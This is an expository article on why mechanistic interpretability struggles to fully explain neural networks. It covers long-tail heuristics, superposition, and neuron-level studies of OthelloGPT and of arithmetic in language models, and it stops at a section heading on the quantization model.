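# Long-tail heuristics in neural networks and the obstacles to complete mechanistic explanation

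## Long-tail heuristics and what a complete explanation requires

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's internal parts, as well as its behaviour, to work out how it computes its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, gives the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode. Published explanations are usually less complete. According to a more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an analysis typically identifies one computation that affects a behaviour, such as a layer retrieving a fact about Paris, but does not establish whether that computation is sufficient or is one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

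Long-tail heuristics are one suspected reason that mechanistic explanations remain incomplete. Many trained networks appear to produce their outputs by adding up a large number of small learned rules, most of which rarely matter or have only a small effect. An explanation that covers the most influential rules can closely match the network's behaviour while omitting most of them.

### The parts of a network

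A neural network is a calculation on lists of numbers, carried out in layers. In the simplest kind of layer, the network multiplies the incoming list by a table of numbers, the weights, and applies a nonlinear function to each result, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is one entry in the resulting list, and its value on a given input is its activation. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on example data (the loss).

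Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that makes its sums explicit. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers or, equivalently, a direction and length in a space with one dimension per number. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each moving information between token positions. An MLP layer contains ordinary neurons and works on each position separately. Every head and every MLP layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Finally, the model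 multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the residual stream is a sum and the last step is linear apart from a rescaling, the logit of any token is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP neuron. An analyst can list these direct terms and rank them by size. Components also affect the logit indirectly, because later layers take their input from the stream and respond to it nonlinearly, and there is no such list for these indirect effects.

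A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with their connections, that researchers believe carries out a particular task. They test this belief by ablation, replacing a component's activation with something uninformative and watching what changes. The choice of replacement affects the results. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average value of earlier ones. They instead replaced activations with their averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name belongs in a given place, which the sentences share, but remove information about which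 name it is.

### Heuristics, algorithms and memorised answers

In this literature, a heuristic is a simple local rule that a network has learned and that is right often enough to help, but not always. A rule is local if one can state it without tracing the rest of the network. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* gives the example of a rule that adds to the evidence for "dog" whenever there is evidence for both dog ears and a dog's snout.

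The contrast with a single algorithm is clearest in modular addition, which is addition on a loop, as with hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, fully reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, the loop had 113 numbers, so a table of memorised answers would need 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The trained network instead uses one much shorter procedure for every pair. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so that rotating by the first number and then by the second gives the answer. During training, the network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the rotation mechanism, and lost the memorised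 material last, under a penalty on large weights.

General-purpose language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four of these models and concluded that they rely on neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. Their running example is the prompt "226 − 68 =". One neuron in Llama3-8B is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns. The patterns listed in a later study, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), include numerical ranges, remainders on division, digit patterns and pairs of identical operands. Each neuron raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, only slightly.

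Such rules could together determine an answer. The range rule leaves 31 candidates. A hypothetical second rule, that a number ending in 6 minus a number ending in 8 ends in 8, leaves 158, 168 and 178. A second range rule, for results between 140 and 165, would leave only 158. None of the three rules performs subtraction, and if one of them fails to activate or has too little effect on the output, the model may give a wrong answer that no subtraction algorithm would give.

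The distinction between heuristics and memorisation is not sharp. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as memorised rules, and the forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* counts a bare lookup (the Eiffel Tower is in Paris) as a heuristic. Unlike a memorised sum, which applies to a single input, a heuristic applies to a whole class of inputs and works badly for some of them. Heuristics are also hard to separate from other kinds of computation, since almost any computation can be broken into simple rules if enough of them are allowed, a weakness the post acknowledges. The post's guess is that explaining a single run of a language model might take between a thousand and a million heuristics. That range isn't based on measurement, but it indicates the scale people in the field have in mind.

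### Rare rules and small contributions

Researchers use "long tail" for two situations that are easy to confuse. In the first, a rule has a large effect on very few inputs. Elhage and colleagues (2021) describe an example in the direct path from input token to output logit, which bypasses every layer. This path often seems to store facts about word pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". That fact affects the output only where "Barack" occurs. In the second situation, a component adds only a little to the result on every input.

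A rule that adds 5 to a logit on one input in 100,000 has the same average contribution as a component that adds 0.00005 on every input. The average hides the fact that removing the rule would probably change a handful of answers completely, while removing the component would have no noticeable effect.

Researchers miss rare rules because they work from samples. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts per operation to locate their arithmetic circuit. A rule that matters on one prompt in a thousand has just under a 10% chance of mattering even once in a sample of that size. Together, rare rules can still affect many inputs. If a network holds 10,000 independent rules, each active on one input in 100,000, then about one input in ten activates at least one of them.

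Small contributions are present in every sample, but each is too slight to stand out when an analyst ablates components one at a time. A model can depend on a group of components even if it performs well without any one of them. In early experiments on GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP layer except the first and the model still did the name task well, but when they removed all the MLP layers after the first, it could not do the task at all. An MLP layer is not a small component, and the layers may duplicate one another's work, which would explain the result. Still, the result shows that we cannot infer that removing a group of components will have little effect just because removing each one does. Much of the case for ignoring a tail depends on that inference.

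A component can also activate rarely and have a small effect. The range neuron in the subtraction example is strongly active on a narrow class of prompts, and even there it affects the output only slightly.

### Criteria for an explanation

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging their circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* adds that an explanation must be comprehensible, meaning that people can understand each rule and how the rules work together, perhaps with help from AI.

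Faithfulness is comparatively easy to measure. Nikankin and colleagues replaced every component outside their circuit with its average activation over arithmetic prompts and recorded the correct answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit. They rescaled the result so that 0 represented the model with everything ablated and 1 the intact model. The circuit scored 0.96, averaged over the four operations. This high score reflects typical performance on prompts that the full model had answered correctly, and it provides little information about the components left out. A component whose effects cancel against those of its neighbours, or which matters only on other prompts, can be missing from the circuit without lowering the score.

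An explanation can therefore be faithful without being complete, as the name task shows. GPT-2 small has a few attention heads, which Wang and colleagues call Name Mover Heads, that copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads that normally do not do this job took it over. An explanation that omitted these backup heads would still match the intact model, but it would wrongly predict that the damaged model fails. A complete explanation must also predict correctly how the network behaves with parts removed, and formal tests of completeness measure this. The team's final circuit has 26 heads, or 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. It did much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest of their tests.

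When a network has a long tail of heuristics, the criteria of completeness, minimality and comprehensibility begin to conflict. A list of several thousand minor rules might be complete, and also minimal if the network uses every one of them, but nobody could hold it in mind. A list short enough to understand would leave some of the rules out.

The long tail might be a product of the units researchers use to describe a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as there is no single correct level at which to study an organism, and that the right division depends on the researcher's purpose. If so, whether an explanation is complete depends on the division chosen. A thousand neurons that each do almost nothing might together form one direction in activation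 space with a definite function, and the tail would disappear if the network were described in those terms. This is a serious possibility and one reason to look beyond neurons, but it helps only if researchers can find better units, which is hard because of the way networks store information.

### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data. When one feature is active, the features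 whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too. The benefit of representing more features outweighs this interference as long as most features are absent most of the time.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the network stores the first minus the second. A positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value the second, so a pair of ReLUs can separate them. The scheme fails only when both are present, because the stored number is then 0 and both appear absent. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, that happens on one input in 10,000. A purely linear readout does much worse, recovering at most half of each feature's variance however rare the features are.

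For larger numbers of features, the survey splits the output of a linear readout into three terms: the signal from the intended feature, cross-talk from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with the readout, and a remainder for whatever the model of features leaves out. Cross-talk has a lower limit because, when d features are stored as unit-length directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two different directions is at least (d − m) / (m(d − 1)). For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is about 0.0009, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.03. A readout of 0.03 could therefore mean that the intended feature is weakly present, or that an unrelated feature is fully present and its direction overlaps with the readout.

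The same confusion affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when features overlap in two successive layers, the effective weight calculated between a feature in one and a feature in the other can be nonzero even if the connection has no useful function. They call these interference weights. In one of the note's toy models, and in earlier work on a real one-layer language model, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. A more principled test is to ablate each weight and see whether the loss rises. But Anthropic was already extracting tens of millions of features from a model, and even ten million features would give 100 trillion pairs to test.

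Whether an explanation should include interference depends on its purpose. The authors, who stress that the note is preliminary, lean towards setting interference aside in safety work because it is noise that does not improve the network's performance, but they say this view needs scrutiny. Interference weights do change outputs, so a complete account of a network's behaviour would have to include them. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong.

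### Three thousand small terms

Suppose 3,000 components each raise or lower a token's logit by 0.001. If they all act in the same direction, the logit changes by 3, which changes the token's odds against any other token by a factor of about 20. If their signs are random and independent, the variance of the total is 3,000 × 0.001² = 0.003, so the typical total is the square root of that, about 0.055, which changes the odds by less than 6%. If they cancel exactly, the total is zero. Each contribution has the same size in all three cases, so we can't tell from that size which case holds.

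The result for independent components is also sensitive to small correlations. If the two components in every pair push the same way 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the total grows by a factor of 1 + 2,999 × 0.01, or roughly 31. The typical total then rises from 0.055 to about 0.30. Detecting a correlation this small in one pair of components would take tens of thousands of observations.

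Suppose there are also ten large components, each contributing 0.5. An analyst who ranks components by size will find these ten first, because each is 500 times larger than any component in the tail. If the tail's contributions cancel, the ten explain the entire effect of 5. If the tail's contributions have independent signs and their sum adds to the effect, the ten typically explain about 99% of it. If all the tail's contributions have the same sign as the ten, the ten explain five-eighths of the effect.

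On any one input, the analyst can find the tail's total by subtracting the ten named terms from the logit. But the signs of the tail's terms can change with the input. Terms that cancel on ordinary text may share a sign on an unusual prompt and add up, and a thousand measurements of a total near zero do not rule this out unless somebody knows why the terms cancelled.

Components of trained networks can reinforce or oppose one another. The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe each push the output slightly towards the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two heads that consistently push against the correct name, and they speculate that this may hedge against confident mistakes. Random signs are a convenient assumption between these extremes, but training adjusts all the components together to reduce a single loss, so their independence needs to be established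 for each network.

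## Neuron-by-neuron studies of Othello and arithmetic

Knowing what some of a network's small contributions do helps researchers work out how they combine. The most direct method is to examine neurons one at a time, looking for the inputs that activate each. Researchers have taken this furthest with the board game Othello and whole-number arithmetic, where they know the right answer for every input and can state candidate rules exactly.

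### The Othello model and its board

Two people play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, taking turns to place discs of their own colour. A legal move must trap a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict moves in this game. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that it has eight layers and 25.3 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal play. The model receives only the list of moves so far, not the rules or the board. Because the moves in the training games were chosen at random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability.

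*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the model on nearly 59,000 positions and found that it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of them.

A move's legality depends on the current board, so researchers looked for the board in the model's activations. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Li and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, but the probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, and these exceeded 99% accuracy from the end of layer 4 onwards. Editing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the model's moves. Singh and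 colleagues erased the probe directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained new probes, which did no better than guessing among three options. This suggests that the model holds only one linear copy of the board at that depth.

A probe can score well even if the network doesn't follow the captures, because the state of many squares can be guessed without them. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compared the probes with summaries of the game in which no disc changes colour, and concluded that the case for an internal board is strongest when the probe's categories are "mine" and "theirs".

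### A rule for A4, B4 and C4

The probes show that the model represents the board, but not how it computes the board from a list of moves. Lin and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in layer 1 that appears to implement one rule for doing this: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron adds to the evidence that B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent.

This rule is likely to be right because A4 is on the edge of the board, and a disc placed there often captures along the row. But the rule ignores who owned B4 and C4, and it does not check that an opposing disc closes the line. Suppose the opponent played A4 to capture along a diagonal, while B4, C4, D4 and E4 all belong to the player about to move and F4 is empty. No disc in the row changes colour, yet the neuron activates and pushes the model's record of all three squares the wrong way. Lin and colleagues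 found that after such a misfire, the model needs more layers to settle the state of B4 and C4, but later layers get them right.

They also applied the board probe after each layer and found that the estimated state of a square often rose and fell several times before settling at about layer 5. A sum of fallible rules would produce this pattern, but so would other kinds of gradual computation. They report anecdotally that rules in the attention and MLP layers often seem to cancel one another. Their best guess was that the model computes the board with many independent local rules, but they could not exclude a single compact algorithm running alongside them.

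### Neurons that detect legal moves

The model must also work out the legal moves from the board. A move is legal when at least one pattern is present in which an empty square is followed by a line of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square. They treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and scored it by F1, a measure that is high only if the neuron is on nearly every time a pattern is present and rarely otherwise. Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 as detectors of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Including every neuron that scored above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%, leaving about 97 patterns with no detector.

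Ablating these neurons changed the output, though not always in the expected direction. In games that contained a neuron's patterns, ablating a detector in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the other squares (0.03%). Ablating a detector in layer 7, the last, raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%. The last layer's detectors therefore lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because training rewards an even spread of probability and earlier layers give some moves too much. Since two neurons with the same trigger can have opposite effects, a list of triggers alone would not predict the output.

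Lin and colleagues found several neurons in the model whose activation depended mostly on the move number and had little to do with patterns on the board. The move number is a useful statistical hint, since corner and edge squares rarely become legal early in a game, but it plays no part in the rules of Othello.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to every neuron. Each tree predicted its neuron's activation from the state of the 64 squares, the last move and the discs that had just changed colour. They then converted each tree into a readable rule, such as "C0 is blank and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variance in activation.

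That 45% depends partly on the method. Each tree could have at most four successive tests, but a move that captures six discs depends on eight squares, so a neuron that detected exactly that pattern would score poorly despite following a precise rule. However, the cut-off is also lenient, because a neuron can pass with nearly 30% of its variance unexplained.

Singh and colleagues then tested the rules by intervention. When they replaced the rule-based neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

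In a finer-grained experiment, the researchers tested whether the neurons act on the particular patterns in their rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons whose rules matched one of the patterns, then compared the effect in positions with only that pattern to the effect in control positions with only the other. Because the effects were weaker near the centre of the board, the researchers also averaged them over the 48 squares outside the middle 4 × 4 block.

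| Effect on the square after ablation | All 60 squares: matching pattern | All 60 squares: control | 48 outer squares: matching pattern | 48 outer squares: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
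| Probability falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The paper's abstract describes the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger than in the controls. That is true of the two strictest thresholds on the outer squares, but the average fall in logit there is less than three times the control's. Judging by the controls, the ablated neurons contribute to a square even when the pattern in their rules is absent, so the rules do not fully describe what the neurons do.

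In about two-thirds of the outer-square positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability after the researchers ablated every neuron they could match to the pattern. They infer that the model has other prediction mechanisms that they are missing. These changes in probability would have been hard to see from a simple accuracy score. On the outer squares, accuracy at ranking legal moves above illegal ones fell only from 99.995% to 99.8%, because a legal move that loses most of its probability usually still ranks above illegal moves with almost none.

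### A negative result on flipped discs

Maar (2025) applied a stricter test to the part of the computation that determines which discs flip. The initial evidence looked promising. One neuron in layer 1, for example, seemed to activate when a disc on H7, G6 or F5 captured a diagonal line ending at C2. Maar defined a family of such rules, each specified by the disc that closes the line, the direction and the number of discs captured. Maar then assigned neurons to a rule if their average activation over 10,000 games was sufficiently higher when the rule applied.

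For a given move, Maar then fixed every neuron at its average activation except those assigned to the rules that applied. If these rules were the mechanism, the unfixed neurons should have been enough to mark the correct discs as flipped. They did no better than a baseline in which Maar ablated all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons had matching rules and so stayed in place.

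Maar had expected the test to succeed and describes the result as mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. Maar also notes that the test covers only one family of rules and that a bug could have caused the result. Still, it is a stricter test of the rules than the ablations by Singh and colleagues, which removed the listed neurons and so could show that those neurons matter. Maar removed everything else, which tests whether the listed neurons are enough.

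Maar also proposed a mechanism based on attention rather than on rules about patterns. Most of the model's attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves, and their attention hardly varies from game to game. Maar suggests that they copy each disc's colour from earlier points in the game, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves at which the disc flipped. The result resembles a weighted average of the model's earlier records of the board, which could help to correct errors. A simplified version of this mechanism reproduced the colours found after the real attention layers with 81.8% accuracy, so Maar calls it a rough approximation. Singh and colleagues accept that their trees cannot find mechanisms like this.

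### Whether a cleaner algorithm was available

A person following a game updates the board after every move, so forty moves take forty updates, each starting from the previous board. OthelloGPT has eight layers. When a layer processes the latest move, it can use only what lower layers have computed for earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is finished in layer 5, the computation for move 21 cannot use it until layer 6, by which point the board after move 21 should already be complete.

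One reply to Lin and colleagues argues from this that OthelloGPT could not contain a module that takes a fully computed board and works out the captures, because the module would need its own earlier outputs as inputs. The model has to work with partly computed boards, and one natural form for these is a guess that is probably right. The reply also questions whether general rules would reduce the computation needed to detect legal moves, since the network would still have to apply each rule separately at every place on the board.

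The reply is tentative and does not prove that no shorter method exists, since some problems that people solve step by step have shortcuts that work in parallel. Lin and colleagues worried instead that the model may be far too large for Othello, which would leave it room to memorise rules that a smaller network would have to compress. But if the reply is right, even a perfect analysis of this network would be a long list, because no shorter method would be available to the network.

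Chess provides a counterexample to the idea that game-playing networks contain only heuristics. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, includes a transformer that takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. The version that researchers study has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). Jenner and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that this network represents moves several turns ahead and uses them to choose the next one. Interventions on the squares where those moves would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice. Some attention heads carry information from the landing square of the third move in the sequence back to that of the first, which would serve no obvious purpose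 in a collection of rules about the present position.

Jenner and colleagues describe limits to the finding. They chose tactically complex positions that favour look-ahead, they could not describe precisely how the network implements it, and they left open how it combines with simple heuristics. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes up that last question. It tests whether look-ahead fails on puzzles that the network "forgets" or operates normally but is outweighed by something else, and concludes that learned priors can override it. Even when researchers find an algorithm, they may still need to account for the heuristics around it to predict the network's move.

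### How researchers found the arithmetic neurons

Language models learn arithmetic as one skill among thousands, so the first problem is to find the relevant parts. Nikankin and colleagues did this by activation patching, which is a form of ablation. They ran Llama3-8B on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", whose answer r is 158, and replaced the activation of one component with its activation on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer r′ is 38. They scored the component's importance as

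E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ],

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the probability after it. The score is high if the swap makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

The few attention heads that mattered each copied information from one operand or the operator to the final position, where the model produces its answer. The first MLP layer processed the operands and operator, while the middle and late MLP layers acted at the final position. A linear probe could reliably read the answer only at that position, from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the MLPs in the second half of the model write it there.

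The researchers then patched the neurons in those layers one by one. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) and fixing the rest at their averages was enough for high faithfulness. (The earlier figure of 0.96 is for the circuit with its MLP layers left whole.) About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the researchers treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four circuits.

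### Following 226 − 68 through the model

A neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. To interpret a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of operands and checked which number tokens its output vector promotes. The output vector of neuron 12,439 in layer 24, the 150-to-180 range neuron described earlier, promotes the same results for which the neuron is active. The team calls this a direct heuristic.

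The prompt also satisfies rules that concern only one number, such as the first operand being even. The output vectors of neurons for these rules often carry information that later layers can use, rather than favouring a particular answer, which makes the neurons indirect heuristics. Many other rules do not apply. Neurons for results between 200 and 290, or for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, should be inactive because the result is 158, which leaves a remainder of 3.

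To classify neurons in bulk, the team compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that each type of rule should cover, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 0.6. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic. The researchers inspected the remaining 9% by hand and could not find clear patterns. They had chosen the rule types after looking at activation patterns, and they name this reliance on human categories as a limitation.

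They tested the classification in two ways. First, they set all the neurons of one heuristic type to zero. On prompts to which that heuristic applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. Accuracy fell no further partly because some neurons fail to activate on prompts their rule covers, and partly because several other heuristics still support the right answer. Second, they listed the heuristics that should apply to a given prompt and removed neurons belonging to those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In a related experiment on another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every training stage they examined.

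The account explains the model's successes better than its mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the failures, although the team had suspected that too few did. The heuristics' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower for the failures, and the team concludes that weak promotion of the right answer is the main cause of errors. This evidence is thin because the difference is slight and the calculation covers only the correct answer's logit. A model also errs when something raises a wrong answer's logit too far, and a component outside the list could do this.

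### Waves, digits and lookups

Other researchers have studied the same skill, sometimes in the same models, and described an orderly method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers below 100 and found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number a approximately as a combination of nine quantities: a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair is a position on a circle. On the circle of period 10, for example, 27 is in the same place as 7, 17 and 37, so the position gives the units digit. In this account, the model adds two numbers by combining their positions on each circle, much as the small modular-addition networks do.

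The evidence for this is substantial but incomplete. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark took the most important 1% of neurons (4,587), replaced each neuron's input with a formula made of these waves, and held all other neurons at their average values. The model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real inputs. But they could not isolate the step that turns the positions of a and b into the position of a + b. They also acknowledge that a model may combine this method with others.

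According to *Close enough?* (2026), Zhou and colleagues (2024) had already found such waves in a version of GPT-2 with extra training on arithmetic. Its MLP layers used long-period waves to approximate the size of the answer, and its attention layers used short-period ones for remainders. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves exist but regard them as part of a more complicated mechanism.

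*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes two parallel pathways that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit with something like a lookup table. A blogger's review of the paper gives the example of a feature that is active when one input ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes outputs ending in 5.

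Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, linked groups of neurons to individual digits of the answer. They ran a model on 347 + 231, which equals 578, and replaced the activations of the units-digit neurons with those from 261 + 512, which equals 773. The intended result is 573, the original answer with a new last digit. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. When the new units digits should have carried a one into the tens, the model mostly changed the last digit and left out the carry, so a different mechanism probably handles carrying.

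### Do these accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. A neuron that is active for even results can be described as following a parity rule, as a wave of period 2, or as informative about the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues looked for such overlaps by plotting the activations of the top neurons in their digit circuits. They found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, though they describe this analysis as small and qualitative.

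In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They located the directions in the residual stream that hold the sum and found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to them, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. These neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

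The neurons within a group work together in a way that can't be seen by classifying them one at a time. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to an arrow whose angle corresponds to 2, the last digit of 22, and the other groups do the same for their own periods. In the period-2 group, one neuron responds to odd sums and the other to even sums. Ablating just these two neurons moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

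This result gives some support to the possibility raised in the previous section, that a long list of neurons might shrink once researchers find better units. The shrinkage is incomplete, however. Ablating the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in layer 18 reduced it to 86%. Most of the new errors in the second case were on sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think their cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods. To steer the model to a chosen answer by editing the waves, they also had to amplify the waves tenfold, which they take as a sign that the waves alone may not fully override later computation.

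Periodic patterns in a model's number representations are also not enough, on their own, to infer its algorithm. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained a transformer and an older kind of network, an LSTM, on identical data. The LSTM's representations had the stronger pattern at period 10, but a linear probe trained to recover a number's remainder from them did no better than chance, while it succeeded with the transformer's. Fu and colleagues also proved that a periodic pattern is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work. In their experiments with models trained only on addition, problems whose answer fits in a single token allowed several strategies, and the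 optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) affected which representations emerged. Nikankin and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Feucht and colleagues all studied problems of that kind, so different models may well have learned different mixtures of strategies.

Researchers still disagree about how organised the computation is and how many neurons take part. Feucht and colleagues identify 28 neurons in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues identify 200 in each of 16 layers. Baeumel and colleagues report that, on average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of their digit circuits. Each team chose its own criterion and threshold for membership, and nothing in the network determines what that threshold should be. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

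### Rules that nobody has listed

All these studies show that certain neurons respond to certain patterns and that removing them does predictable damage, but neither finding rules out other mechanisms in the network. If a hundred other neurons also raised the logit of 158, the range neuron would have the same activation pattern, and removing it could do the same damage. OthelloGPT, for example, plays almost perfectly, yet about 97 of the patterns that make a move legal have no known detector. Either those patterns rarely determine whether a move is legal in random games, or unidentified parts of the network handle them.

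The list also depends on the inputs that researchers try. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* ranked neurons separately for equations, word problems and Python code that pose the same arithmetic problems. The three rankings agreed most when the researchers kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and agreed less as they included more. Lower-ranked neurons are therefore more specific to one format, and a study of equations alone would miss many of the neurons used for word problems. The shared neurons are clearly more powerful. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But those activations come from a run in which the model had already found the answer, so this result does not show that the format-specific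 neurons do nothing.

Removing everything that is not on the list is a better check, but it still depends on a sample, which can miss rare rules. Among all additions of two non-negative whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, only about one in a thousand has identical operands, as in 212 + 212, so an explanation that omitted the neurons for identical operands would usually be just as accurate on a random sample of 100. Nikankin and colleagues could find these neurons because they plotted activations over the whole grid of operand pairs, where identical operands form an easily recognised diagonal line. An equally rare rule without a recognisable shape could go unnoticed in both the plot and the test.

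## Measurements of how skills and contributions are distributed

Researchers can plot an arithmetic neuron's activation for every pair of operands, but they cannot run a language model on every possible text. They have instead used the way errors shrink as models get larger to estimate how many rare rules a model needs for ordinary text. Small contributions to a prediction are easier to study, because anyone with access to the weights can split the prediction's logit into its terms and count them.

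### The quantization model

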